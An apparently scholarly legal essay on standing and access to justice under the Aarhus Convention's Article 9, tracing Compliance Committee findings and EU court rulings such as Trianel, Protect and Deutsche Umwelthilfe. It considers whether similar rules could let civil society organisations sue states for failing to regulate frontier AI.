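# The Aarhus Convention's right of access to justice as a model for public-interest lawsuits over technological risk and frontier AI

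## Who may sue when a risk falls on everyone

The Aarhus Convention is a 1998 treaty on the public's rights in environmental matters. Its parties are the European Union and 47 states, most of them in Europe and Central Asia. Each party must give people access to the environmental information its authorities hold and a say in certain decisions. It must also let them challenge those decisions, and other breaches of environmental law, before a court or another independent body. Environmental organisations may bring such challenges even when they have suffered no harm themselves. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, presents a difficulty familiar to environmental lawyers, because its gravest risks would fall on whole populations and nobody can name the victims beforehand.

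### Standing and diffuse risk

Before a court considers whether anyone broke the law, it considers whether the claimant has standing, which is the legal entitlement to bring a particular claim before a particular court. If the claimant lacks standing, the judges do not consider the argument, however strong it is.

If a factory leaks solvent into a neighbour's well, practically every legal system lets her sue. She can point to the well, her medical bills and the factory, and a judgment in her favour would remedy her own loss. If that factory and several hundred others emit a gas that slightly raises the chance of lung disease across the whole country, the total harm may be far greater, but it is visible only in statistics. No resident can show that the gas has hurt her more than it has hurt anyone else, or that it has hurt her at all. Such a risk is diffuse, meaning that it falls on a population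 rather than on identifiable people.

The defendant is also likely to be different. The neighbour sues the factory, while people worried about the gas will often want to sue the state for setting no limit on it or for ignoring the limit it set. That adds another step between the defendant's conduct and any harm to someone's lungs.

Legal systems deal with such a claim in several ways. The strictest approach allows only people who can show personal harm to sue. The most permissive is the *actio popularis*, a claim that anyone may bring in the general interest without being personally affected. Association standing falls between the two. It allows an organisation to sue for its members or for other affected people, usually on conditions about its purpose or record.

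### The two fears behind standing rules

Some fear that wide standing will overwhelm the courts with lawsuits and turn judges into policymakers. The first worry is less serious, because a court can dismiss hopeless claims early and a single suit by an organisation may replace thousands by its members. The second is harder to answer. If a judge orders tighter limits for an entire industry, the decision will bind millions of people who are not in the courtroom and who elected a legislature to weigh such matters. Some of them would face higher prices or lose their jobs.

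The opposite fear is that the law will not bind anyone because nobody can sue to enforce it. A government could then be sued for injuring one person but not for injuring everyone a little.

The United States Supreme Court faced both fears within about a year. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), a large conservation group challenged plans for a ski resort in California's Mineral King Valley. The appeal court had ruled that "club concern without a showing of more direct interest" did not give the group standing, a passage the Supreme Court quotes in its judgment (reproduced on Justia). The Supreme Court also ruled against the group, holding that even decades of concern and expertise did not give it standing when it had not alleged that its members used the valley.

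In *United States v. SCRAP* (1973), five law students had formed an association, Students Challenging Regulatory Agency Procedures, to contest a 2.5% surcharge on nearly all railway freight. They argued that higher freight charges would put recyclable goods at a disadvantage against raw materials, so industry would mine and log more. Some of that timber and ore might come from the Washington area, and more rubbish might end up in its parks, where the students hiked and fished. The Court warned that a claim must be more than "an ingenious academic exercise in the conceivable" (FindLaw's text). But it also reasoned that if shared injury ruled out a lawsuit, "the most injurious and widespread Government actions could be questioned by nobody". It held that the students had standing, at least at that early stage, when judges take the allegations as true. They did not get their injunction, because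 the Court found that the lower court had no power to suspend the surcharge. American courts have since demanded more concrete harm than the students offered.

*SCRAP* rightly rejects the argument that an injury stops counting once enough people share it. But it leaves the other problem unsolved, because the students still had to tie the surcharge to their own hikes. It is a little odd that a group of experts with no hikers among its members would have failed where five students who hiked and fished succeeded.

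Half a century later, the European Court of Human Rights expressed the same two fears in the climate case *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024). The Court reasoned that if judges define victims broadly, people will use lawsuits to change general policy, upsetting the separation of powers, but if judges define victims narrowly, even obvious failures of government may leave people's rights without any judicial protection.

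The common argument that harms shared by everyone should be left to elections is a good one when the dispute is about what the law should be. It is weaker when officials disregard a law the legislature has already passed, since voters seldom choose a government because a factory's smokestack went uninspected. The argument also assumes that those who will bear the harm can vote. The European Court of Human Rights noted that the people whom climate change will hurt most are at a "distinct representational disadvantage", because much of the harm will fall on later generations.

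### The Aarhus Convention's answer

The Convention grew out of Principle 10 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Principle 10 states that environmental issues are best handled "with the participation of all concerned citizens". It calls for access to information held by public authorities, a chance to take part in decisions, and effective access to courts and administrative proceedings, "including redress and remedy". The declaration was soft law, meaning that it stated principles but was not legally binding.

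Turning it into binding law took six years. Pallemaerts recounts in *Environmental Human Rights* that governments negotiated the treaty within the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), a regional body whose members include the United States and Canada as well as the European states. They adopted it at a ministerial conference in Aarhus, Denmark, on 25 June 1998, and it entered into force on 30 October 2001, after sixteen ratifications. The United States and Canada chose not to take part in the negotiations and have not joined the treaty. A younger treaty, the Escazú Agreement, serves a similar purpose in Latin America and the Caribbean, and Barritt and Leino-Sandberg call it the Convention's sister.

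Western Europe was slow to join. Going by the dates in the Dutch Treaty Database, only two of the first sixteen parties, Denmark and Italy, were then members of the EU; most of the others had been Soviet republics or part of the Eastern bloc. Germany ratified in 2007, Ireland in 2012 and Switzerland in 2014. The EU itself joined in 2005, and all 27 of its member states are now parties. Belarus left in October 2022. Guinea-Bissau became the first African party in 2023, and Uzbekistan joined in 2025, bringing the total to 48.

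Day's *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance* describes how the British government refused in late 2025 to endorse a decision requiring it to comply with the treaty. The treaty is also short of money. In *Aarhus Convention* (2026), the EEB, a federation of environmental campaign groups, complained that most parties had still not paid what they owed, while the volunteer lawyers who examine complaints against parties had a record number of cases.

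The treaty's full title names its three rights. The text, which the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office (2005) printed for Parliament, spells them out:

- **Access to information.** Anyone may ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason. The authority must normally answer within a month, and may refuse only on listed grounds, such as national defence or commercial confidentiality.
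- **Public participation.** When an authority decides whether to permit certain activities, it must tell the people concerned early enough for them to have a say.
- **Access to justice.** People can have a court or another independent body review refusals of information, permit decisions and breaches of environmental law, on the terms that Article 9 sets.

These rights depend on one another. A group needs the emissions data to know that a plant has broken its limit, and if it then cannot sue, it can only hope that the authority will act. The preamble states that organisations should have access to the courts so that the public's legitimate interests are protected and "the law is enforced", which was also the concern in *SCRAP*.

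Standing under the Convention depends largely on the definition of "the public concerned", which covers people whom an environmental decision affects or is likely to affect, and people with an interest in it. Organisations that promote environmental protection and meet the requirements of national law "shall be deemed to have an interest". Such an organisation therefore need not find a member who is personally affected, as the Sierra Club failed to do. This is still not an *actio popularis*, because a person who merely has an opinion about the decision gets no such presumption. But the Convention sets only a minimum, and parties to the Convention may allow such people to sue as well.

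Whether the Convention also creates a right to a healthy environment is disputed. Article 1 mentions the right of every person "of present and future generations" to an environment adequate to health and well-being, and Pallemaerts takes this as explicit recognition of a substantive human right. The United Kingdom declared on ratification that the phrase expresses an "aspiration" and that the only legal rights it undertook to guarantee are the three procedural ones. The British reading fits the grammar better, because Article 1 obliges each party to guarantee information, participation and access to justice *in order to contribute* to protecting the wider right. The wider right is therefore the purpose of the duties rather than one of them, and a claimant who uses the Convention to get into court will usually need some other law to win.

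### Frontier AI and the two kinds of failure to regulate

Some AI harms fall on identifiable people, as a factory's pollution falls on its neighbours. A patient who receives the wrong dose because a hospital relied on a faulty model can show a specific injury and knows whom to sue. The risks that dominate the debate over frontier AI tend to fall on everyone. When the developer Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with only basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. That November the company disclosed that hackers, whom it judged to be working for the Chinese state, had used its Claude models to attempt break-ins at about thirty organisations, with the AI carrying out most of the work. Developers have released considerably stronger models since then.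 Once such an attack has happened, its targets can complain of an ordinary injury. A month earlier, when regulation would have helped, nothing distinguished them from any other organisation with a computer network.

A claimant suing over AI risk is in one respect in a weaker position than one suing over climate change. The Strasbourg judges could start from "cogent scientific evidence" that climate change was already raising rates of illness and death. The evidence for the most serious AI risks comes from tests, near misses and forecasts, so the size of these risks is uncertain, and they also fall on everyone.

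A complaint that a state has failed to regulate AI can mean either that the state has no rule or that it has one and does not apply it. For example, the legislature may never have required developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, or a statute may require the tests but the regulator never asks for the results. The public is equally exposed in both cases, but the judge's task is very different. If a regulator ignores a statute, the judge can compare its conduct with the text. Without a statute, the judge must first establish that a constitution or human rights treaty imposes a duty to legislate, and then decide how much legislation would have been enough, which makes the fear of judges making policy much more forceful.

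Human rights law can require a state to protect people's rights as well as to refrain from violating them. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that in dangerous fields this duty to protect, known as a positive obligation, requires a state to put a regulatory framework in place and apply it effectively, so a state can breach the duty by failing to do either.

Many disputes concern a rule that exists but is too weak. These belong with disputes over missing rules, because the claimant wants something that the legislature did not enact. Ziegler (2026), in *EU's Aarhus Regulation cannot be used to challenge indirectly...*, reports a recent example. Two civil society groups asked the European Commission to review its own rules on how much greenhouse gas each EU country may emit, arguing that they were not ambitious enough. The Commission declined, and the EU's General Court upheld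 the refusal on the ground that the Commission was only implementing targets set by others. Although the groups had found a procedure that let them into court, they were objecting to targets that the legislature had set.

The Convention has a similar gap. Its definition of a public authority excludes bodies acting in a "legislative capacity", so it does not cover a parliament's failure to pass a law. This is often a manageable problem for environmental groups, because decades of legislation on air, water, waste and wildlife give them many existing rules to enforce. There is much less law on frontier AI, and it is newer. Could a treaty or national statute modelled on the Aarhus Convention let civil society organisations sue a state for failing to regulate frontier AI, and if so, what duty would the court hold the state to?

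## What Article 9 of the Convention guarantees

Article 9 sets out the Convention's right of access to justice. Each of its first three paragraphs covers a different kind of complaint, and the fourth sets minimum standards for every procedure a state provides.

Article 9 gives people who live downstream of a chemical plant very little recourse if the plant obeys its permit but releases a new substance that no law regulates. They may be just as worried as they would be if the authority had granted the permit without consulting anyone, or if the plant discharged more than a sound permit allowed and the regulator did nothing, but Article 9 gives them more recourse in those two cases.

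### "The public" and "the public concerned"

The Convention grants some rights to "the public" and others only to "the public concerned". Under Article 2(4), any individual or legal entity, such as a company, belongs to the public, and so do the associations and groups they form, subject to each country's law or practice. This definition covers practically everybody.

The public concerned, the smaller group of affected or interested people under Article 2(5), varies in size with the activity. The Compliance Committee, the expert body that examines complaints against parties, has reasoned that a nuclear power station may concern more people than a tannery does. The Committee interprets the definition broadly in the findings collected in *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004-2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026). Tenants count as well as owners, and so do anglers who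 want a river to stay fishable, even if they have no legal right at stake. People around an especially dangerous installation can belong to the public concerned even if an accident is very unlikely, because the Committee considers how bad the accident would be as well as how likely it is.

States set the requirements that environmental organisations must meet to count automatically as part of "the public concerned", but the Committee insists that these requirements be clear, not excessively burdensome and not unreasonably exclusionary. Germany did not comply because it excluded every organisation without open membership and full voting rights for members. Sweden used to require at least 2,000 members. The EU's Court of Justice found that this violated the EU legislation implementing the Convention, and Sweden changed its law, according to UNECE's *The Aarhus Convention* (2014), a non-binding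 guide to the treaty.

### Article 9(1): refused information

Suppose an angling club asks the authority for measurements of what the plant discharges and gets no reply. Article 9(1) entitles anyone to a review if an authority ignores their request for environmental information, wrongly refuses it or answers it inadequately. Making the request is enough to give the club standing, so it does not have to show that it fishes in that river. It can argue that the authority missed the deadline or had no valid ground for refusing.

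The state can have the complaint heard by a court or by another independent and impartial body established by law. If it chooses a court, it must also offer a quick procedure that is free or inexpensive. In Poland, for example, a higher administrative body must review the refusal within a month, free of charge, and the applicant can still go to court afterwards.

The final decision must bind the authority. When a Moldovan agency withheld copies of land rental contracts after an appeal court had ordered their release, the Committee found Moldova in breach. It also found against Norway, where a complaint to the parliamentary ombudsman had taken nearly two and a half years.

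### Article 9(2): permits granted without consultation

Article 9(2) covers decisions subject to Article 6, the main provision on public participation. These are mainly permits for activities listed in an annex to the treaty, such as refineries, nuclear reactors and chemical plants, along with other projects that may significantly affect the environment. The Convention, as printed by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, requires the authority to let people comment while all options are open and to take due account of their comments. An authority that permits a chemical plant without taking these steps has acted unlawfully, even if the plant turns out to be clean.

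Members of the public concerned can challenge the permit on procedural grounds, such as the missing consultation, or on substantive grounds, such as conditions laxer than the applicable technical standards. Both are questions of legality, and the Convention does not require a court to decide whether the river would be better off without a plant. A win on procedure alone may not last, because the authority can hold the consultation and then issue much the same permit. Even so, the Committee reasoned in a German case that courts may not routinely dismiss procedural complaints on the ground that the outcome would have been the same.

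A state may choose between two tests for standing. It can require claimants to have a "sufficient interest" or, if its administrative law works that way, to maintain that the decision impairs one of their rights. An environmental organisation would normally fail the second test, because it does not own the affected land or water and has no health of its own to be harmed. Article 9(2) therefore treats qualifying organisations as having both a sufficient interest and rights that can be impaired, so a state cannot exclude them by choosing the stricter test.

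States have more freedom with individuals, but they must use it consistently with the paragraph's stated aim of "wide access to justice". In a Danish case the Committee accepted that a claimant's distance from a project may matter a great deal, but not that it may be the only criterion. States may require claimants to try administrative appeals before going to court, but they may not restrict lawsuits to those who took part in the original procedure. The Czech Republic was found in non-compliance for applying such a rule to organisations.

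### Article 9(3): a plant that breaks its limits

If the plant has a lawful permit but violates it, the downstream residents have to rely on Article 9(3), which lets members of the public challenge acts and omissions by private persons and public authorities that "contravene provisions of [the state party's] national law relating to the environment".

UNECE gives almost the same example, a facility that exceeds the wastewater limits in its permit. An organisation might sue the operator for an order to stop the discharge, or start an administrative procedure against it and take part as a party. It could also bring a challenge against the regulator. In a case against Kazakhstan, the Committee reasoned that a general failure to enforce environmental law is an omission that people must be able to challenge. In a Czech case about noise, it found standing rules too strict because nobody could challenge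 either an operator that exceeded the legal limits or the authority that allowed it to do so.

Article 9(3) covers any provision of national law that relates to the environment in some way, even one in a planning, tax or shipping statute. EU law counts as national law in the member states. Claimants can start the procedure by alleging a breach, without first proving it or waiting for harm. Schneider and Andrusevych include a finding about Polish forest management plans in which the Committee reasoned that Article 9(3) is not limited to breaches that have caused damage or are about to. The residents can therefore rely on a reading above the limit even if no fish have died. This is probably the most useful feature of Article 9(3) for anyone who wants to act against a risk before it materialises.

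States may provide an administrative procedure instead of a judicial one, and may use civil, administrative or criminal law. But claimants must be able to take an active part in the review, so a right to write to an authority and ask it to act is not enough. States also decide who may sue, because the right belongs to members of the public "where they meet the criteria, if any, laid down in its national law". The Committee has found that this discretion covers only the choice of claimants, so a state may not exempt whole categories of unlawful conduct from challenge.

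Organisations have a guaranteed interest under Article 9(2) but not under Article 9(3), partly because of the wording. Article 9(2) refers to "the public concerned", which is defined to include qualifying organisations, while Article 9(3) refers to members of the public in general. This difference probably reflects a compromise over scope. Article 9(2) applies to a limited set of decisions in which organisations already have a right to take part, and the lawsuit protects that right. Article 9(3) applies to any breach of environmental law by anyone, including a private landowner who fells trees illegally, and no earlier procedure shows who is involved. UNECE notes that Article 9(3) covers far more conduct than the two paragraphs before it and gives states more flexibility.

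Taken literally, though, the clause about national criteria might allow a state to set criteria that no organisation could meet.

### How strict may the criteria be? The Belgian case

In January 2005 Bond Beter Leefmilieu Vlaanderen, a Belgian environmental organisation, complained to the Compliance Committee about the country's courts, which were applying the ordinary standing test to environmental organisations that challenged building permits and land-use plans. The test required claimants to show a direct, personal and legitimate interest, which is hard for an association that exists to protect nature in general.

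The Committee adopted its findings in case ACCC/C/2005/11 in June 2006. It accepted that the Convention does not oblige states to allow an *actio popularis*, but found that they may not use the clause on national criteria as an excuse for rules so strict that they "effectively bar all or almost all environmental organizations" from suing over breaches of environmental law. The Committee added that access should be "the presumption, not the exception".

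In *Compliance by Belgium with its obligations under the Convention* (2008), the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee nevertheless did not find Belgium in breach, because all the judgments in the complaint came from cases that had begun before the treaty entered into force for Belgium. The Committee warned that Belgium would be in breach if its courts did not change their approach, and with the government's agreement it recommended legislation and efforts to make judges aware of the treaty. By early 2008 the Convention was part of Belgian magistrates' training. A bill to let organisations bring collective actions before the Council of State, the highest administrative court, had lapsed around an election and was back in Parliament. A later report from EUFJE, a forum of European environmental judges, still listed reform proposals as pending.

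The Committee's test is looser than its language about presumptions suggests. A rule that excludes 99 organisations in 100 plainly fails, but it is less clear whether one that excludes half would. In a Danish case, ACCC/C/2006/18, a man complained that he had no means of challenging the culling of certain birds. The Committee considered Danish law as a whole, asked whether it effectively barred the public in general from challenging such acts, and found no breach. A state is therefore not in breach just because one claimant could not sue, if others could have. The Committee did find Austria in breach, because its organisations had practically no access outside a few permit procedures. It accepted Sweden's newer rule, which requires an association to have 100 members but admits smaller ones that have been active for three years and can show public support.

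### Article 9(4): remedies, speed and cost

The residents gain very little if a court annuls the plant's permit three years after production began, so Article 9(4) requires every procedure under the earlier paragraphs to provide "adequate and effective remedies" and to be fair, equitable, timely and not prohibitively expensive. Where appropriate, the remedies must include injunctions, which are orders to do or stop doing something. An interim injunction keeps matters as they are until the court has heard the whole case.

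A complaint against Spain, ACCC/C/2008/24, shows how such a remedy can exist in law but be unavailable in practice. Opponents of a building project asked a court to suspend a land allotment plan. The court refused, saying the request was too early because construction could not start without further decisions. When the further decision came, they asked again, and the court said it was too late because the new decision rested on earlier ones that had not been suspended. The second ruling took eight months, and the builders had started work by then. The Committee found Spain in breach.

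States may let judges decide whether to halt a project when someone sues, rather than halting it automatically, but the judges must assess the environmental risk themselves instead of relying on the authority's view. States also choose how to keep costs down, whether through legal aid, fee waivers or limits on what a losing claimant pays. UNECE describes this as a duty of result, so a state whose courts remain unaffordable has not met it, even if it has tried such schemes.

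### The purposive and the narrower reading

Kelleher, in *Systemic climate change litigation, standing rules and the Aarhus Convention*, argues that judges should read Article 9's repeated references to national law purposively, meaning in light of what the treaty is meant to achieve. The paper focuses on lawsuits against a state's climate policy as a whole, where everyone suffers some harm and many of the worst-affected people have not yet been born.

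Kelleher starts from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a treaty's words take their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Drawing on Barritt's work, Kelleher finds three relevant purposes in the Aarhus Convention: promoting environmental rights, making governments accountable, and stewardship, meaning care for the environment on behalf of nature and later generations. If stewardship is a purpose, a "sufficient interest" need not be a personal one, and people alive today, or an organisation, could go to court to defend the interests of later generations. Kelleher concludes that Article 9 requires, rather than merely permits, states to adopt inclusive standing rules in such cases. The Committee's insistence on wide access supports this view.

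A government that prefers tighter rules on who can sue can also rely on the Vienna Convention by stressing the ordinary meaning of the text. Article 9(2) applies "within the framework of its national legislation", Article 9(3) leaves the criteria to national law, and the Committee itself accepts that an *actio popularis* is optional. The parties' conduct also gives this reading some support. Kelleher records that the EU ratified with a declaration containing reservations about Article 9(3), and that in 2014 the European Commission abandoned a proposed directive on access to justice because some member states resisted it. On the narrower reading, a state may keep an interest test or a membership threshold that excludes many claimants, as long as a realistic number can still sue.

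Kelleher has the better argument on Article 9(2), where the binding text includes the aim of wide access. On Article 9(3), the states' position is stronger, and the Belgian finding is a safer guide to the minimum they must provide. But this disagreement is mostly about who may sue. Even if a judge accepts that an organisation speaks for future generations, the organisation must still identify a law that the government or the polluter has broken.

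### A substance that no law regulates

Suppose, finally, that early studies link the plant's new substance to liver damage, and that no statute, regulation or permit condition limits it. The angling club can request whatever measurements the authority holds and enforce that request under Article 9(1). If the plant needs a new permit, the club can raise the studies during the consultation and challenge the decision under Article 9(2) if the authority ignores them. But an Article 9(3) claim will fail, even with undisputed standing, excellent evidence and a fast, inexpensive court, because the operator has broken no national law and the regulator has no limit to enforce.

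A substance that seems unregulated may still be covered by existing law. The permit may contain a general duty to prevent pollution. In the United Kingdom, the law of private nuisance allows property owners to sue over smoke, smells or chemicals that spoil their use of their land, and the Committee treats it as law relating to the environment. A statute may also require a minister to set limits for a class of chemicals by a certain date. If the minister misses the date, the absence of a limit is itself a breach, and Article 9(3) applies. Article 9(3) therefore covers a failure to apply existing rules, but it covers a failure to adopt new ones only where existing law requires their adoption.

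Article 9 does not cover Parliament's inaction, but the Committee interprets the exclusion for legislative bodies narrowly. A parliament counts as a public authority when it approves a particular project, as does a government while it drafts a bill. Article 8 also requires states to "strive to promote" public participation while authorities prepare regulations that may significantly affect the environment. If the ministry drafts a limit for the new substance, the club should therefore have a chance to comment, but the Convention does not oblige the ministry to draft one.

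## How the right became enforceable in national courts

A state that disregards Article 9 breaches a treaty, but the breach does not necessarily help a claimant in a national court. If a statute allows people to sue only when their own rights are affected, the judge will usually apply the statute, and the breach becomes a matter for the Compliance Committee and other governments.

Claimants in the EU are better placed. The EU is a party to the Convention, so the treaty is part of EU law and takes precedence over national legislation. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, can therefore tell national courts how to interpret the treaty. It usually does so when a national court pauses a case and sends the Court of Justice questions about EU law. The national court then decides the case in line with the answers.

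National judges mainly wanted to know whether Article 9 has direct effect, meaning that it is precise and unconditional enough for a claimant to rely on it in court without further legislation. The Court of Justice gave different answers for Article 9(2), which covers permits that require public participation, and Article 9(3), which covers other breaches of environmental law.

### Trianel: rules that protect everyone

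The German company Trianel planned a 750-megawatt coal-fired power station in Lünen, within eight kilometres of five protected nature areas. In May 2008 the district authority gave it a partial permit and a preliminary decision that there were no legal objections to the project. The regional branch of Friends of the Earth Germany asked a higher administrative court to annul both.

The judges agreed with the organisation that the permit was unlawful. The EU's Habitats Directive, which member states must carry out through their own legislation, allows an authority to approve such a project only after ascertaining that it will not harm the protected areas. The assessment for Lünen had not ruled out significant effects. But the German statute let environmental organisations rely only on rules that "confer individual rights". Rules on nature and water mostly protect the general public and gave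 individuals no rights, so the organisation could not use them to challenge the permit.

A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether Germany could require environmental organisations, like individuals, to base their claims on individual rights. The Court answered in *Bund für Umwelt und Naturschutz Deutschland, Landesverband Nordrhein-Westfalen eV v Bezirksregierung Arnsberg* (2011), better known as *Trianel*. The EU had copied Article 9(2) of the Convention into its directive on environmental impact assessment, including the sentence that treats qualifying organisations as having rights that can be impaired. The Court reasoned that this sentence would achieve very little if organisations could invoke only the rights of neighbours, because most environmental law protects the public interest. It held that organisations must also be able to invoke national rules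 that implement EU environmental law. Germany could keep its restriction for individuals, but not for organisations.

The Court also held that the copied sentence has direct effect. States have considerable freedom to decide what counts as an impaired right in general, but the sentence about organisations is precise, and states have no discretion over it. German judges therefore had to apply it even if their own statute conflicted with it.

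*Das Klagerecht von Umweltverbänden nach dem Urteil des EuGH* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2011), a paper by the German parliament's research service, explained that the old law let environmental organisations challenge breaches of rules that serve only the general interest within "very narrow limits" set by the nature conservation statute. By 2017 the German legislature had dropped the requirement that the breached rule confer individual rights.

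*Trianel* depended on a directive that repeated the Convention's wording and applied only to projects likely to have significant environmental effects. The EU had no general directive binding the member states on Article 9(3), so claimants had to rely on the Convention's own, much looser text.

### The Slovak brown bear case: no direct effect

The Court had dealt with Article 9(3) two months before *Trianel*. A Slovak association, Lesoochranárske zoskupenie VLK, asked the environment ministry to recognise it as a party to proceedings about exemptions from wildlife protection, including protection of the brown bear. Party status would have allowed it to go to court, but the ministry refused. The Slovak Supreme Court asked the Court whether the association could rely directly on Article 9(3), and eight governments submitted observations.

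In *Lesoochranárske zoskupenie VLK v Ministerstvo životného prostredia Slovenskej republiky* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that claimants could not rely directly on Article 9(3) of the Aarhus Convention. The article leaves the criteria for claimants to national law, so its effect depends on further national rules.

The Court of Justice then relied on other grounds to give the association much of what it wanted. EU law protects the brown bear, and a state's procedural rules must not make EU rights "in practice impossible or excessively difficult to exercise". National judges therefore had to interpret their rules on standing, "to the fullest extent possible", so that an environmental organisation could challenge a decision that might breach EU environmental law.

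This helps when a statute is ambiguous. If a law gives party status to anyone with a "legal interest", a judge can decide that an organisation devoted to protecting bears has one. If the law expressly excludes environmental organisations, a judge may not interpret it to admit them. After 2011 a state could therefore still keep organisations out if it drafted the exclusion clearly enough.

### Protect: setting the national rule aside

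In the next case, an Austrian ski-lift company wanted to extend the permit for a snow-making facility with a reservoir fed by a small river, the Einsiedlbach. An environmental organisation called Protect objected that the noise would drive away protected birds, several species of which had already disappeared from the area. It later argued that the existing facility had damaged the river. The district authority granted the permit in November 2013.

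According to ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation, Austria gave environmental groups party status only in procedures involving an environmental impact assessment and in some industrial emissions cases. The snow-making permit fell under the water statute, where the parties were the applicant and people whose own rights were affected, such as holders of fishing rights. Others with an interest could give their views but not object, and only a party could then go to court.

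The authority denied Protect the status of a party and rejected its objections because the organisation had not claimed any rights of its own under the water statute. A regional court then dismissed Protect's lawsuit, holding that it had lost its status as a party by not invoking such rights in time.

In *Protect Natur-, Arten- und Landschaftsschutz Umweltorganisation v Bezirkshauptmannschaft Gmünd* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union repeated that Article 9(3) has no direct effect. But this time the Court read it together with Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees an effective remedy before a court to anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated.

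The EU's Water Framework Directive obliges states to prevent rivers from deteriorating. When Austria decides who may enforce that obligation, it is implementing EU law, and the Charter binds member states whenever they do so. Austria must therefore provide effective judicial protection. That protection must extend to environmental organisations, because Article 9(3) would lose its "very substance" if national criteria could deny them any right to sue. An Austrian judge must first try to interpret the national rules so that the organisation can be heard. If that proves impossible, the judge must disapply the rule that prevents it, deciding the case as if that rule did not exist.

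One can object that this is circular, because Article 47 protects people whose EU rights have been violated, and it was far from obvious that an organisation has a right to a clean river. The Austrian court first asked whether the directive gave the organisation any such right. The Court of Justice replied that the directive's duties are binding and would lose much of their force if neither the people affected nor environmental organisations could rely on them in court. On this view, having a right means little more than being able to hold an authority to a clear duty. That stretches the ordinary meaning of the word, but otherwise hardly anyone could have enforced the binding duty to protect rivers.

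The Charter does not apply to a national environmental rule with no connection to EU law. The Convention still binds the state in such a case, but *Protect* does not require a judge to disapply a statute that bars organisations from court.

### Deutsche Umwelthilfe: challenging the approval of a product

The legislation at issue in *Trianel* was written for projects at particular sites, such as power stations and ski resorts, but the next German case concerned software in cars.

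Volkswagen had sold diesel cars, including the Golf Plus TDI, with a valve that feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine to reduce polluting nitrogen oxides. The software controlling the valve had one mode for the official laboratory test and another for the road. On the road it recirculated less exhaust, and the cars exceeded the legal limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen did not tell the German Federal Motor Transport Authority about this software when it applied for type-approval, the official certification that a model meets the technical requirements. One approval covers every car of that type.

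In October 2015 the authority ordered Volkswagen to remove the software. The company produced an update that made the valve's operation depend on the outside temperature. Recirculation stopped below -9°C, ran at 85% between -9°C and 11°C, and reached 100% only above 15°C. The average temperature in Germany in 2018 was 10.4°C, so recirculation was reduced in ordinary conditions. The authority approved the update in June 2016.

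Deutsche Umwelthilfe, an environmental association, sued in April 2018 to have the approval annulled. EU law prohibits "defeat devices", which it defines as design elements that sense factors such as temperature or speed and make emission controls less effective in normal use. The association argued that the updated software was still a defeat device.

German law gave the organisation no standing. The ordinary rules on standing did not help because the ban on defeat devices protected the public rather than individual citizens. The special statute for environmental organisations covered the authorisation of a "project", a planning term for fixed installations and direct interventions in the landscape, which does not include products such as cars. The legislature was almost certainly aware of this difference, because the legislative materials for its 2017 amendment of the statute expressly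 stated that the changes did not extend to products.

The administrative court in Schleswig-Holstein saw practical reasons for this exclusion, since authorities approve a great many products and manufacturers need to know that an approval will last. The Convention's reference to national "criteria" may have let a state choose which decisions organisations could challenge, as well as which organisations could sue.

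In *Deutsche Umwelthilfe (Reception des vehicules a moteur)* (2022), the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that reading and agreed with the Compliance Committee that the criteria may limit only who can sue. The judgment could oblige a German judge to disapply a German statute, which the Committee's findings do not.

The transport authority also argued that the vehicle regulation was not environmental law, because the EU had adopted it under its power to harmonise the internal market. The Court looked instead at the regulation's purpose, which is to cut nitrogen oxide emissions, and said that the technical character of the ban on defeat devices "in no way alters" that purpose. This reasoning probably matters for other technologies, since many rules that protect people from dangerous products are also technical market rules.

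The Court also rejected the argument based on the large number of approvals. It found nothing in Article 9(3) that limits lawsuits to decisions with serious consequences, and added that a type-approval is not minor because it affects many vehicles. The first reason, unlike the second, would also cover the approval of an obscure component, so organisations can contest small decisions as well as large ones.

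Allowing Deutsche Umwelthilfe to sue also did not create an *actio popularis*, a lawsuit that anyone may bring without a personal interest in the case. Germany had already set conditions for organisations to represent environmental interests in court, such as three years of activity and membership open to supporters, and Deutsche Umwelthilfe had met them. The Court reasoned that an approved association is sufficiently concerned by a breach of EU environmental law to challenge it.

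The judgment also explains more clearly than *Protect* how a provision without direct effect can help to displace a statute. Article 9(3) alone cannot compel a judge to disapply national law, but Article 47 of the Charter can, because it is "sufficient in itself" and needs no further legislation. Article 47 also limits the discretion that Article 9(3) leaves to the states. The German court therefore had to look for an interpretation that admitted the association and, if it found none, disapply the provisions that excluded it.

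The Court also interpreted the ban. Volkswagen's approval relied on an exception for devices needed to protect the engine and ensure safe operation. The judges held that the exception covers only devices that prevent immediate risks of engine damage or accident, serious enough to create a specific hazard during driving, and only if no other technical solution existed at the time of approval. High research costs or more frequent servicing do not meet this test, and the exception cannot justify a device that operates for most of the year. When the case returned to Schleswig, the administrative court ruled for the association in February 2023, almost five years after it sued and more than six years after the approval.

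The law firm Noerr wrote in *ECJ expands standing to bring an action to EU vehicle type approvals* that the importance of such a lawsuit "can hardly be overestimated". In *The Court of Justice confirms environmental NGOs can challenge all violations*, Dabrowska expected the largest effects in Central and Eastern Europe, where several countries still let organisations challenge only certain permits and planning decisions.

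This case is the closest decided parallel to an organisation contesting a regulator's approval of an AI model. The association disputed an expert authority's judgement about software that had originally behaved differently under test, in a product whose air pollution harmed the public at large. But it had an approval decision to challenge and a defined legal prohibition to test that decision against. If developers can release a model without approval, a claimant has no such decision to challenge, although it might still complain that a regulator has ignored a breach of existing rules. A European AI rule with no connection to the environment would also fall outside Article 9(3). Article 47 would still guarantee a remedy to people with rights under that rule, but a claimant could not use the Convention to argue that organisations must have such rights.

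### Urgenda and Climate Case Ireland

These rulings help organisations that can cite a specific rule of EU environmental law. When organisations sued governments over climate policy as a whole, their standing depended much more on national law. The Dutch and Irish supreme courts disagreed on whether an organisation may rely on individuals' human rights.

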